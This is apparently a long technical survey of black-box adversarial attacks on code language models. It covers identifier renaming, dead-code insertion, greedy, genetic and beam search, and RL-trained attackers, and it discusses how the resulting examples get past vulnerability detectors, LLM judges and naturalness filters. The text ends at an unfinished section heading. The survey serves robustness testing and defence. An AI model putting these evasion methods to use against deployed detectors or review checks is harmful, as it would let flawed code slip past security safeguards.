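# Learned and search-based black-box attacks on code language models

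## What these attacks are and why testers use them

A black-box adversarial attack on a code language model is a method of finding small changes to a program that make the model answer wrongly, using only the model's outputs as a guide. Most of these changes do not alter the program's behaviour. For example, the attack may rename a variable throughout or add a line that never runs. Testers use these attacks to find out how much a model's answers depend on the names and layout of code.

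One example is a short C function in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022). It comes from a dataset for vulnerability prediction, the task of deciding whether code contains a security flaw.

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

A classifier built on CodeBERT, a widely used code model, correctly classified a C function that returns true when a buffer's offset is zero. Yang and colleagues then renamed both occurrences of the variable `buffer` to `queue`. This changed the classifier's prediction, although a C compiler produces the same instructions from either version.

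In this example, the CodeBERT classifier is the target model, meaning the model under test. Renaming a variable throughout is a semantics-preserving edit, which changes a program without changing its behaviour, and the renamed function is an adversarial example. Let f be the target model and x a program for which it gives the correct answer y. An edited program x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y and x′ obeys the rules of the test. *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) sets strict rules, requiring x′ to satisfy the grammar of the programming language and to produce the same output as x on every legal input. Among the programs that f originally handles correctly, an attack's success rate is the share for which it finds such an x′.

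### What code models do

A code language model is a neural network that takes program text as input, produces it as output, or does both. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 papers, divides these models' tasks into understanding and generation. Understanding tasks include vulnerability prediction and clone detection, where the model decides whether two code fragments do the same job. Generation tasks include summarizing a function in English, translating code from one programming language to another, and repairing faulty code.

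Encoder models such as CodeBERT suit the understanding tasks. CodeBERT's developers trained it largely by hiding tokens (the words, word fragments and symbols that make up a program) and having it predict them from the code on either side. The trained network turns a program into vectors of numbers, and a developer can fit a small classifier on top. Generative models, such as Codex and Code Llama, produce output one token at a time, each based on what came before. Some models, such as CodeT5, combine an encoder with a decoder that generates the output.

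The architecture matters to a tester because it determines what a wrong answer looks like. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so its errors are easy to identify. A generated repair can be partly right, or correct but worded differently from the reference answer. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) reports a small experiment in which the repair model VulMaster correctly inserted a check that stopped a program from reading past the end of a buffer. After the researchers renamed the variable `plenbytes` to `nbytes`, the model inserted an irrelevant function call instead, and the flaw remained. One of the researchers judged the repairs for ten programs and found that the three models tested failed 40 to 70% of the time after renaming. Ten programs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the results show that renaming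 can mislead models that generate repairs as well as classifiers.

### Why accuracy on ordinary code is not enough

Testers use these attacks because a model's accuracy on unedited code may not show how robust it is to edits. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, compared six large language models and one smaller model as vulnerability detectors and found little correlation between the two. Renaming worked against all seven models. Some teams already use such detectors as automatic pass/fail checks before new code enters a project. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) found that detectors with high detection rates on unedited code can have very low resistance to small edits.

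Newer and larger models have reduced the problem unevenly. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) used CruxEval, a test of whether models can work out how short programs execute. GPT-5.2 scored 99.24% on the original programs and about 76.4% on versions with renamed variables. The other frontier model in the comparison was less affected, and most models' scores fell only slightly.

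Code edits also affect AI agents, which can open files, run code and try again. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues asked agents to find a known flaw in a real codebase and write an input that triggers it (*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, October 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 63.3% of the time on the original code, 45.0% after stock edits such as renaming and adding dead code, and 36.8% after edits modelled on ordinary maintenance, such as moving repeated statements into a helper function. Zhu and colleagues present this as a possible defence against hostile agents, but it is a robustness failure for anyone who relies on an agent to audit code.

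Both of these experiments applied each kind of edit and recorded the model's answers without using them to choose later edits, which measures how the model copes with a typical change. An adversarial attack uses the model's responses to search for edits that do damage. It therefore comes closer to finding the worst case, which a security team needs to know about. A model can do well on the first kind of test even if, for most inputs, some renaming makes it fail.

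Attacks also supply examples for adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples to the training data and retrains the target model. Yang and colleagues report that adversarial training with examples from their own attack raised CodeBERT's accuracy on that attack's examples by 87.59%, but this figure does not measure robustness to other attacks.

### What the tester can see

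A tester with black-box access can send programs to the target model and see its outputs, but not its weights or gradients. Each call to the model is a query. How much a query reveals varies a good deal, and papers that all use the term "black-box" may assume quite different amounts.

The most informative form of feedback is a set of class scores. Suppose a classifier gives a function a 95% probability of being safe, and renaming an identifier lowers that to 70%. The classifier still labels the function safe, but the tester now knows that the renaming helps and can add more edits to it. The attack that renamed `buffer` to `queue` relies on these scores.

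If the target returns only labels, a tester can't tell a renaming that changed the model's confidence from one that had no effect, because the answer is "safe" both times. One way round this is to attack a surrogate model, which the tester controls and uses in place of the target. Chen and colleagues describe SCAD, a method for disguising who wrote a program, which trains a surrogate and uses it to work out its edits. SCAD caused error rates above 30% in systems that identify programmers by their style.

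When the target model generates text, the tester has to measure how much the attack damaged that output, usually by comparing it with a reference answer. *CodeAttack* (2022), which attacks translation, repair and summarisation, scores English summaries with BLEU, which is based on shared word sequences, and scores code with CodeBLEU, which combines shared tokens with the similarity of the two programs' syntax trees and data flow. The attack also uses the output logits, the raw scores behind each generated token, so its results depend on more access than a text-only service would give.

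Gradient-based attacks need even more, because the tester must calculate how the model's error would change with each possible edit, and that requires the weights of the target model or a close imitation. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) presents an early example called DAMP. It renamed `array` to `ttypes` in a Java sorting function, which changed a model's label from "sort", at 98.54% probability, to "contains", at 99.97%.

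### Search each time, or train once

With a search-based attack, a black-box tester puts the effort into each program separately. The attack tries many candidate edits, observes the target model's responses, and stops when it finds an adversarial example or runs out of queries. It then starts over on the next program, so even if the same renaming would work on a hundred functions, a plain search has to find it again for each one.

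A learned attack puts much of that effort into training. The tester first trains a policy, a model that maps a program to probabilities over possible edits, by running it on many programs against the target model. The trained policy can then propose edits to a new program immediately, and testers hope it will need few queries. Attack-time effort is the queries and seconds spent on one new input. It doesn't include training, so a comparison based on it alone makes the learned attack look more efficient than it is.

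Whether an attack policy is worth training depends first on how many functions a team will check. A team has little reason to train one to check fifty functions once, but more reason if it checks thousands after every release and the policy still works on the updated model.

It also depends on whether the target model's weaknesses repeat from one program to the next, since otherwise a policy has nothing to reuse. There is some evidence that they do. STRATA, an attack in Chen and colleagues' review, picks replacement names largely by how frequent they are in code, without using gradients, and still outperformed an earlier gradient-based method. But *A Small Leak Sinks All* (Li and Tang, 2025) measured which positions in a program matter most to different code models and found surprisingly low correlation between models, so a policy that has learned where to edit for one model may have learned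 rather little about another.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

There is no list of correct edits for the policy to imitate, because finding those edits is the problem it is being trained to solve. Reinforcement learning can train the policy without such a list. The policy acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts so that high-scoring choices become more likely.

*Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) applies standard reinforcement learning terms to code edits. The state is the situation in which the learner must choose, here the current program. An action is one edit, such as renaming a variable or converting a `for` loop into a `while` loop. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. The reward is the number the learner is trained to increase; a simple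 version is 1 when the target model errs and 0 otherwise. An episode is one attempt, starting with the original program and ending when the attack succeeds or reaches its edit limit.

If θ stands for the policy's adjustable weights, τ for the sequence of states and actions in an episode, and R(τ) for the episode's total reward, training tries to maximise the average reward:

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) · R(τ), summed over all possible episodes τ

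Here p_θ(τ) is the probability that the policy with weights θ produces episode τ. Listing every possible episode is out of the question, but a standard result gives the direction in which to move the weights from a sample of them:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · ∇ log p_θ(τ) ]

Training runs some episodes, then shifts the policy's weights so that the choices made in high-reward episodes become more probable. Suppose an untrained policy is equally likely to rename `buffer` to `queue` or to `data`. If `queue` changes the target model's prediction and `data` does not, the update makes `queue` more likely. Because the policy is a neural network, the update also affects its choices on similar programs, and any ability to handle programs it has never seen comes from this.

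The method also suits black-box testing because the second formula depends on the target model only through R(τ), a number computed from that model's outputs. The tester computes the gradient with respect to the weights of the policy, which the tester owns.

### From sampling to trained attackers

Black-box attacks on code classifiers go back at least to 2019, when Quiring and colleagues used a tree search to disguise the authorship of programs. MHM, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, randomly renames identifiers and accepts or rejects each change according to the target model's confidence. It became a common baseline for later search-based attacks, including the one that produced the `queue` example in 2022.

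Attacks began using reinforcement learning in 2021. *Generating Adversarial Examples of Source Code Classification Models* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presented QMDP, which uses Q-learning, a technique that estimates the long-run value of each available action. In the same year, CloneGen, the system behind the clone-detector study, used an agent to choose among fifteen kinds of edit. This took 168 hours for 52,000 programs, while random edits took less than one hour. CARL (Yao and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy built on CodeBERT to propose its changes in a single step, and used it to attack models for summarisation, translation and repair.

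An attack that uses reinforcement learning is not necessarily a learned attack in the sense of using a policy trained beforehand. HABITAT (Li and Tang, 2025) uses bandits, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how well each option has worked. It does much of its learning while attacking a given program and stores what succeeded for later use.

Recent work on ordinary text also uses trained attackers. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) trained one against models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it cut the models' accuracy to 2% within 20 queries. Against generative models, the trained attacker consistently did more damage than an untrained version of itself, and it beat a strong optimisation-based attack in four of six settings.

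## Deciding which edits are allowed and what counts as success

An attack's success rate depends on the rules of the test as well as the target model. Before comparing attacks, a tester has to decide which edits to allow, which programs to attack, which wrong answers count as successes, and how to check that an edited program is still a fair test.

The choice of allowed edits can greatly change an attack's success rate. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) present Strike, which combines renaming with changes to a program's structure, in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*. Against CodeBERT, Strike's success rate averaged 76.95% across three tasks, but it fell to 63.04% without the structural edits and to 28.89% without renaming. If one attack may only rename and another may also insert code, the difference between their success rates is partly due to the edits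 each is allowed.

### Edits that preserve behaviour, and when they do

*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) collects 94 kinds of edit that 28 publications present as semantics-preserving. Variable renaming was the most common, appearing in 25 of the 28. Each kind of edit preserves behaviour only under certain conditions, and a tool that ignores those conditions will sometimes change what the program does.

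Renaming a variable is safe if the tool changes every occurrence of it, leaves everything else alone, and picks a name that is not already in use. If a function already has a variable called `queue`, renaming `buffer` to `queue` can merge the two variables or stop the code from compiling. Renaming a function is riskier, because other files may call it by its old name.

Dead code is code that never runs or whose result the program never uses. A block inside `if (false)` is safe as long as it compiles. Strike inserts lines that do run, such as a temporary check of a local variable, and these must not change existing variables, call other functions or leave the function early. Even a line that only reads a value can cause an error. In Java, copying the first element of an array throws an exception if the array is empty. Log statements are a borderline case. In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial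 Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) treat adding one as semantics-preserving, but it produces extra output, so the tester has to decide whether logs are part of a program's behaviour.

Loop and branch rewrites are easier to get wrong. Here is a `for` loop in C, followed by a careless conversion to a `while` loop:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
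    total += a[i];
}

int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    total += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

In the `for` loop, `i++` runs after every pass, including those that `continue` cuts short. In the `while` loop, `continue` skips `i++`, so the program hangs at the first negative number. Rewriting a condition can also change what the program does. Turning `a < b` into `b > a` is harmless for ordinary variables, but swapping the two halves of `p != NULL && p->size > 0` makes the program dereference `p` before checking whether it is null. Rewrites of this kind are still worth testing. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applied four of them to vulnerability detectors, and most of the detectors lost some performance.

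Two neighbouring statements can change places only if neither affects the other, which is hard to tell from their text. `lock(&m);` and `count++;` share no variable, but in a program with several threads the lock may protect `count`.

Strike uses a language model to write its structural edits, and the model may not follow its instructions. Duan and colleagues therefore audit every final program before counting it as a success. The audit compares the syntax trees of the original and final programs and marks each edit as passed, failed or unverified.

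| Edit | What the audit requires | Passed | Failed | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Consistent change within the variable's scope, no name clash | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |
| Dead code | Original statements unchanged; new lines do not assign to existing variables, call functions or transfer control | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Statement reordering | Same statements; apparent dependencies keep their order | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
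| Loop and branch rewrites | Same conditions, body, loop updates and side effects | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |

Duan and colleagues do not claim that these checks prove the programs are equivalent. The empty-array read and the misplaced lock would both pass under the conditions listed.

Published tools can be much less reliable on new data. Hort and colleagues took 39 edits from the code of four publications, ran them on C and C++ functions from the vulnerability dataset Devign, and read up to 20 results for each. They rejected 23 of the 39 for changing the code's behaviour. One tool moved the declaration of a loop variable into the first loop, which left a second loop using an undeclared variable. Another tool's renaming did not account for assembly code inside C functions.

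A single bad result was enough to reject an edit, so the rejection of 23 of the 39 edits does not mean that the same share of edited programs was wrong. Developers had also built some of the tools for other kinds of data. Still, a tester should read a sample of a borrowed tool's output before trusting it. The 16 sound edits still exposed weaknesses, as two vulnerability detectors changed their predictions in 49% of cases.

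### Free token replacement

*CodeAttack* has much looser rules. It replaces the tokens that most influence the target model with alternatives suggested by CodeBERT. A replacement must belong to the same class as the original, such as keyword or identifier, and may contain one operator more or fewer. The attack can change up to 40% of the tokens, provided that the cosine similarity between the original and edited code is at least 0.5. The rules don't require the edited program to compile or behave as before. The aim is code that looks much the same to a human reader, as text with a typo does.

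One of the published examples shows what this allows. The first line below is from the original C# program, and the second is the attack's version:

```csharp
for (int j = 0; j < mbr.NumColumns; j++)
for (int j > 0; jj < mbr.NumColumns; j++)
```

The edited line is not valid C#, and the program has no variable called `jj`. In another example, the attack dropped an argument from a function call.

Edits like these make it unclear what a "success" means. In C#-to-Java translation, for example, the tester scores the model's output against a reference translation of the original program. If the attack has removed an argument, a faithful translation will also leave it out and score lower. The attack then counts as a success even though the model correctly translated the program it received. Free token replacement may be a reasonable test of how a model handles typos and half-finished code, but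 its success rate counts both model errors and correct responses to a changed program.

There is little evidence that CodeAttack's outputs are valid code. Three annotators checked the syntax of a random sample of 60 programs and judged 70% of the C# programs, 60% of the Java and 76.19% of the Python to be correct. It is unclear whether the sample was 60 programs per language or 60 in all. It was probably 60 in all, because 16 out of 21 gives 76.19% and no whole number out of 60 does. With about 20 programs per language, each percentage would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points.

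The check shows that a substantial minority of outputs, perhaps a third, were not valid code. It can't show how many of the others kept the original program's behaviour, because the annotators looked only at syntax. Another published example changes the type `byte` to `bytes`, which is grammatical but will not compile unless the program defines a type called `bytes`.

### When an attack has succeeded

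An attack on a classifier usually counts as successful if it changes the model's prediction from the right label to a wrong one. For vulnerability detection, reporting the two directions separately helps because a missed flaw and a false alarm have different consequences. Strike did about equally well in both directions against CodeBERT, making 99.23% of vulnerable functions look safe and 98.50% of safe functions look vulnerable.

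Even with this simple criterion, success rates depend heavily on the data and on how well the model has learned the task. ALERT, the attack by Yang and colleagues that renamed `buffer` to `queue`, succeeded against CodeBERT on 50.49% of eligible programs in Duan and colleagues' vulnerability test. It succeeded on 0.14% in Du and colleagues' test on Java programs from Juliet, a suite of programs written to contain known flaws. CodeBERT was right only 63.76% of the time on Duan and colleagues' data before any attack, and a model that is often close to guessing should be easy to push into a wrong answer.

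Summaries have no label to change, so both Du and colleagues and Duan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the new summary's BLEU-4 score falls to zero. In practice, this means that it shares no run of four words with the reference summary. This criterion is easy to apply, but it can count a correct summary as a successful attack and miss an incorrect one. If the reference is "Returns true if the buffer is empty", the summary "Checks whether a buffer has no data" is correct but scores zero, so the attack is counted as successful. The attack is counted as a failure if the new summary is "Returns true if the buffer is full", which is wrong but shares several four-word runs with the reference.

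Duan and colleagues also exclude programs whose summaries scored zero before the attack, since the attack could otherwise get credit for failures it didn't cause.

CodeAttack counts a sufficiently large drop in score instead. If f is again the target model, x the original program, x′ the edited one and Q the BLEU or CodeBLEU score of the output, the attack succeeds when

Q(f(x)) − Q(f(x′)) ≥ φ

where φ is a threshold that the tester chooses. A low threshold gives a high success rate. When CodeAttack targeted the CodeT5 model's repairs, it reported success on 99.36% of programs, yet the average CodeBLEU score fell only from 61.13 to 53.21. On PHP summaries it reported 88.32% success against CodeBERT while the average BLEU score fell from 19.76 to 10.88, so many of those "successes" probably still shared some wording with the reference. The zero-score rule would have counted them as failures.

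Success rates based on different criteria therefore can't be ranked together, whether the comparison is between attacks or between tasks. Du and colleagues found average success rates of 24.39% for clone detection, 22.62% for vulnerability detection and 52.25% for summarisation, and concluded that models are less robust when they generate text. They may be right, but the summarisation models started with average BLEU-4 scores of only 15 to 19, so there was little overlap to lose, and a harmless change of wording could have been enough to count as a success. A tester who has saved the models' outputs can partly settle this by scoring them again under both criteria.

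### Parsing and running the edited program

Parsing is the check on an edited program that takes the least computation. Strike parses candidates with Tree-sitter, a tool that supports many programming languages, and discards those with syntax errors. Parsing catches a missing bracket but not an undeclared variable, a wrong type or an infinite loop.

Running the original and edited code is a much stronger check, but it needs a complete program with inputs, and most datasets in this field consist of isolated functions. Duan and colleagues could run programs only for vulnerability detection, using Juliet. They put each edited function back into its source file, left everything else unchanged, and compiled and ran both versions in the same environment. For a safe function, both versions had to finish normally with the same output. For a vulnerable one, the edited version had to produce the same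 category of failure as the original, such as the same type of memory error.

About 88% of the eligible cases gave a reliable result, and in 98.39 to 98.78% of these the edited program kept the original's verdict. Counting only attacks that passed the test lowered Strike's success rates by 1.1 to 1.5 points, to between 96.35 and 97.62%, so broken programs explain very little of its success on this task. However, the test covers only the inputs that were run, and a vulnerable function could change in other ways while still failing with the same type of error. There was no execution test for clone detection or summarisation.

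There is also some doubt about which programs these figures describe. Duan and colleagues name the dataset as Juliet, but their reported training, validation and test sets add up to 27,318 functions, exactly the size Hort and colleagues give for Devign. The target models' accuracy of 64 to 65% is also typical of Devign. Devign's functions come from open-source projects and would take far more work to run than the Juliet test files. Anyone relying on the execution results should first check which dataset the released code loads.

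### Similarity scores and edit counts

When testers can't run the code, they often report how similar the edited version is to the original. CodeBLEU, one such measure, is a poor guide to whether the program still works. In one *CodeAttack* comparison, an attack designed for ordinary English replaced the C# keyword `public` with `citizenship`. The result was not valid C#, but it scored 95.11 out of 100 on CodeBLEU because almost everything else matched the original.

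CodeBLEU is also a poor guide to whether new names are sensible. Renaming `buffer` to `queue` or to `xq7` gives the same score, since neither matches the original token. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures with human ratings of how natural renamed code looked, and CodeBLEU's correlation with those ratings averaged 0.04. These weaknesses matter more when a quality score is part of the reward for training a policy, as Chen and colleagues report for CARL, because training will reinforce bad edits that the score doesn't penalize.

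Embedding similarity did better in the same comparison, with an average correlation of 0.44. It is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that a model such as CodeBERT produces for the two programs. But the scores tend to fall in a narrow range. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, every attack averaged between 93 and 99% on every task, including an attack that copies blocks of code from unrelated programs. Flipping a comparison can change what a program does while barely changing its vector. Strike uses CodeBERT similarity to choose among its candidate edits, which partly explains its high score on the same measure.

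Edit counts are easier to interpret. Du and colleagues report the share of identifiers changed, the share of all tokens changed, and the edit distance, which is the number of characters that must change to turn one version into the other. These counts don't measure whether the code still works. Renaming one variable that appears thirty times changes thirty tokens without changing the program's behaviour. Many of CodeAttack's outputs were not valid code, even though it changed fewer than three tokens on average in most of its experiments.

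These measures are useful mainly for comparing attacks that follow the same rules. Du and colleagues compared four renaming attacks and found that the two using random replacement names, MHM and WIR-Random, had the highest average success rates and also produced code that differed most from the original. They suggest that strange names may produce programs unlike the model's training data, which makes errors more likely. If so, part of MHM's advantage comes from names that no developer would choose. A tester interested in everyday robustness should limit replacements to names a developer might use, while one worried about a deliberate attacker may not want to.

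### Human raters and language-model judges

Human raters can judge whether an edit looks like something a developer would write. Duan and colleagues asked 12 experienced programmers to rate 330 pairs of original and edited programs from 1 to 5 for naturalness and similarity. Strike scored well on both, and the raters agreed moderately well (0.679 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the raters saw only ten examples of each attack for each combination of task and model, and Duan and colleagues didn't ask them whether the programs still did the same thing.

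People can also understand code despite errors that would stop a compiler. Annotators rated CodeAttack's edited programs 4.14 out of 5 on average for ease of understanding, even though 24 to 40% of the programs sampled for a separate syntax check failed it.

Language models can rate far more programs than people can. Mu and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate more than 50,000 successful examples from four renaming attacks, covering three target models and three tasks. They showed GPT-4 the original and edited programs side by side, labelled as such, and asked how well each new name fitted its role and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. GPT-4 gave each example a score from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated code that scored 2 or less as unnatural and easy to identify as an attack. They used these scores to conclude that over 80% of the examples from leading renaming attacks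 were detectable.

The share varied widely between attacks and tasks. For MHM and WIR-Random it was at least 97% everywhere. For ALERT, which is designed to choose names that suit their context, it was 92 to 96% on CodeBERT's two classification tasks and 76% on summarisation. For BeamAttack, Du and colleagues' own method, it fell to 53 to 57% on summarisation.

Here, "detectable" means detectable by a judge that sees the original program next to the edited one and already knows which is the attack. A reviewer who sees only the edited program has a harder job. GPT-4 rated only successful attacks, so the study does not show how it would have scored an ordinary developer's renaming under the same prompt.

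The ratings are least certain for the more careful attacks, where they matter most. Six human annotators gave the same score as GPT-4 for 86% of MHM's examples but only 49% of ALERT's, although 90% of the ALERT scores were within one point. With the cut-off at 2, one point can decide whether an example counts as detectable. The results are good evidence that random renaming produces odd-looking code, but weaker evidence of the exact share of detectable examples from the more careful attacks.

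Judges also have biases that affect how they rate code edits. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that language models rated code more favourably when it had longer variable names or comments asserting that it was correct, and that larger models were not reliably more resistant. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes similar shifts when the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers changes. A renaming attack could therefore earn a better naturalness score just by choosing longer names. Testers can check for this by having the judge score harmless renamings of different lengths.

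Mu and colleagues then trained a smaller model, EP-Shield, to score names the same way and replace those that look unnatural. At a cut-off of 2, it wrongly flagged between 4 and 9% of unedited programs, depending on the task. After it cleaned up successful attacks on CodeBERT, the target model again gave the correct answer for 98.81% of them in clone detection, 95.93% in vulnerability detection and 91.08% in summarisation. These rates may be optimistic, because EP-Shield's training prompts included the original program, which a filter in real use would not have. Even so, a team that already runs such a filter should put it in front of the target model during testing, and count an attack as successful only if it gets past both.

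## Searching for an adversarial version of each input

Most search-based attacks follow the same loop for each program. The attack lists the places it may edit, such as the variables in a function, and generates candidate edits for each. It ranks the places by how much the target model seems to rely on them, tries the candidates, and keeps the one that worsens the model's output the most. It stops when the model fails, when no places are left, or when it runs out of queries.

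The attack compares candidates using a score, which Duan and colleagues write as A(x). For a classifier, A(x) is the probability the target model gives to the correct label. For summarisation, it is the BLEU-4 score of the model's summary against the reference. A lower score means the candidate does more damage. Both versions require the correct answer, which a tester with a labelled dataset already has.

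### Why an attack cannot try everything

This C function has three variables, `values`, `count` and `total`:

```c
int sum_all(int *values, int count)
{
    int total = 0;
    while (count > 0) {
        count--;
        total += values[count];
    }
    return total;
}
```

If an attack has 30 candidate names for each variable, each variable can keep its own name or take one of the 30 others. A function with three variables then has 31 × 31 × 31 = 29,791 possible versions, including the original, and a function with ten variables has about 820 trillion.

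Greedy search needs far fewer queries. In the first round it changes one variable at a time and tries all 30 names for each, which takes 90 queries. It keeps the renaming that lowers A(x) most and does not change that variable again. The second round therefore takes 60 queries and the third takes 30. Not counting the initial query on the original function, a full greedy pass needs at most 180 queries for three variables and 1,650 for ten.

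### Ranking first: ALERT and CodeAttack

ALERT, the renaming attack by Yang and colleagues, saves queries by fixing the order of the variables before it tries any names. It first masks each occurrence of a variable and uses CodeBERT to generate 60 suggestions for it, then keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the original name's.

To rank the variables, ALERT replaces one occurrence at a time with a token meaning "unknown" and records how far the target model's confidence falls. A variable's importance is the sum over all its occurrences:

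importance(v) = Σᵢ [A(x) − A(x with occurrence i of v masked)]

In `sum_all`, the three variables occur nine times between them, so the ranking takes nine queries plus one on the original. ALERT then takes the most important variable, tries its 30 names, keeps the best, and moves to the next. That adds at most 90 queries, for about 100 in all. The drawback of this saving is that the order stays fixed even if the first renaming changes which of the other variables matters most. The ranking also favours variables that appear often, because it sums over occurrences.

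*CodeAttack* applies the same idea to every token, including keywords and operators. To score a token's influence, it masks the token and measures how far this lowers the sum of the logits that the target model assigns to the tokens of its original output. For each of the most influential tokens, CodeBERT proposes 50 replacements, and the attack discards those that break its rules on token class and operators. It tries the rest in turn and stops as soon as the output's quality has dropped by the chosen threshold. If no replacement is enough, it leaves one in place and moves on to the next token. The published pseudocode does not show how it chooses which one to keep.

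Stopping at the first sufficient replacement keeps the query count low. CodeAttack averaged 21 to 37 queries per program on translation and repair, and 183 to 315 on PHP summaries. GraphCodeBERT is a relative of CodeBERT that also uses data flow. BERT-Attack, a greedy attack designed for English, lowered the CodeBLEU score of GraphCodeBERT's translations by 30.3 points, using 176 queries per program. CodeAttack lowered it by 28.0 points, using 21. Ranking every token takes one query per token, so a tester comparing query counts should check whether they include the ranking.

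### What greedy search misses

Greedy search evaluates each renaming by its immediate effect, so it can miss two renamings that work only together. Suppose a classifier labels `sum_all` correctly and gives the correct label these probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

| Name used for `values` | Name used for `count` | Probability of correct label |
|---|---|---|
| `values` | `count` | 0.90 |
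| `items` | `count` | 0.80 |
| `queue` | `count` | 0.86 |
| `values` | `head` | 0.91 |
| `items` | `head` | 0.79 |
| `items` | `size` | 0.72 |
| `queue` | `head` | 0.35 |

Greedy search picks `items`, which lowers the score to 0.80, if no other single renaming lowers it further. It then tries names for `count` and picks `size`, which lowers the score to 0.72. If renaming `total` lowers the score only a little more, the attack fails. Using `queue` and `head` together would have changed the classifier's prediction, but the search never tests that pair because `queue` gave a higher score than `items`, and `head` on its own slightly raised the classifier's confidence.

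A failed greedy attack therefore doesn't prove that the program has no adversarial version within the rules. Several attacks add ways to reach such pairs, all of which require extra queries.

### Accepting a worse step: MHM

In each iteration, MHM picks a variable and a replacement name largely at random, then uses the target model's confidence to decide whether to accept the change. It sometimes accepts a renaming that makes the model more confident in the correct label.

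The method comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a general technique for exploring a very large set of possibilities while spending more time on the promising ones. In its simplest form, every version x has a weight w(x), and the sampler accepts a move from x to x′ with probability

min(1, w(x′) / w(x))

The sampler always accepts a change that raises the weight and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which can help it reach a pair of renamings whose first step lowers the weight. Suppose the weight is the probability of a wrong answer, 1 − A(x). Renaming `count` to `head` lowers the weight from 0.10 to 0.09, so the sampler would accept it nine times out of ten. It could then complete the pair by renaming `values` to `queue`.

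MHM's weakness is that it has to find both names by chance. It draws them from a large fixed collection without considering the surrounding code, so it renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` in the short function where ALERT chose `queue`. Du and colleagues ran MHM with its usual settings of 100 iterations and 30 candidate names per iteration, which allows up to 3,000 candidates per program.

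To compare the two searches fairly, Yang and colleagues gave MHM the same candidate names as ALERT. Against CodeBERT, MHM's success rate averaged 24.99% over vulnerability detection, clone detection and authorship attribution (identifying who wrote a program). ALERT's greedy pass alone reached 34.30%, with 82.57% fewer queries. Because both searches used the same names, the gap is good evidence that ranking variables and testing names systematically works better than random proposals, at least within 100 iterations.

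### Recombining partial solutions: ALERT's second stage

When its greedy pass fails, ALERT runs a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines and alters them. Each candidate assigns a name to each variable. The starting population has one candidate per variable, which renames only that variable, using the best substitute the greedy pass found. For `sum_all`, one candidate might rename `values` to `items`, another `count` to `size`, and the third `total` to `result`.

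Each round produces 64 new candidates. The algorithm makes each one by crossover with probability 0.7, joining the first part of one list to the second part of another. This can combine `items` and `size` in one program. Otherwise it uses mutation, which gives a randomly chosen variable a random name from that variable's list. The algorithm queries the target model on the new candidates and keeps those that lower the model's confidence most, holding the population at its original size.

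For three variables, ALERT allows 15 rounds, or up to 960 new candidates, compared with 90 in the greedy pass. It may still fail to find both `queue` and `head`. Neither name is in the starting population, so mutation must introduce both, and with a population of three, ALERT may discard one before the other appears.

In the CodeBERT experiments, the genetic stage raised ALERT's average success rate from 34.30% to 39.06%. The gain was largest for authorship attribution on GraphCodeBERT, where the success rate rose from 46.79% to 61.47%. Full ALERT used 49.62% fewer queries than MHM, while the greedy pass alone used 82.57% fewer, so adding the genetic stage nearly tripled the number of queries. A tester with a limited number of queries might skip the genetic stage and attack more programs instead.

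### Keeping several candidates: beam search

Beam search works like greedy search, except that it keeps the best k versions after each step instead of only the best one. With k = 2, a search that starts with `values` would keep both `items` and `queue` if no other name scored below 0.86. When it reached `count`, it would try `head` with each and find the pair.

Keeping k versions can multiply the number of model queries by k. *TABS* (Choi, Kim and Lee, 2022) offsets this by testing fewer candidates for each version. It attacks code search models, which predict whether an English search query matches a piece of code, and it edits only the search query. For each word, a language model generates 50 replacements. TABS keeps the ten closest in meaning to the original word in that sentence, then tries them on each of five versions. Each step therefore tests 50 candidates, the same number as greedy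 search with all 50 replacements.

Choi and colleagues tested each part separately on 1,000 examples, with a loose limit on how far the query's meaning could drift.

| Attack | Successes | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack (greedy, 50 replacements) | 792 | 84.2 |
| Beam search only | 882 | 162.7 |
| Filtering only | 780 | 29.2 |
| TABS (both) | 874 | 50.4 |

Filtering removed most of the queries but very few of the successes, so most of the 50 replacements were probably not worth testing. Beam search then found about 90 more adversarial examples. Doubling the beam to ten versions added only 16 more and used 23 more queries per example.

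BeamAttack, by Du and colleagues, applies beam search to variable names. It groups the names by the kind of statement they appear in and starts with the groups where renaming is most likely to succeed. In their experiments, renaming variables inside `for` and `if` statements was the most effective.

### Moving towards the best version so far: HogVul

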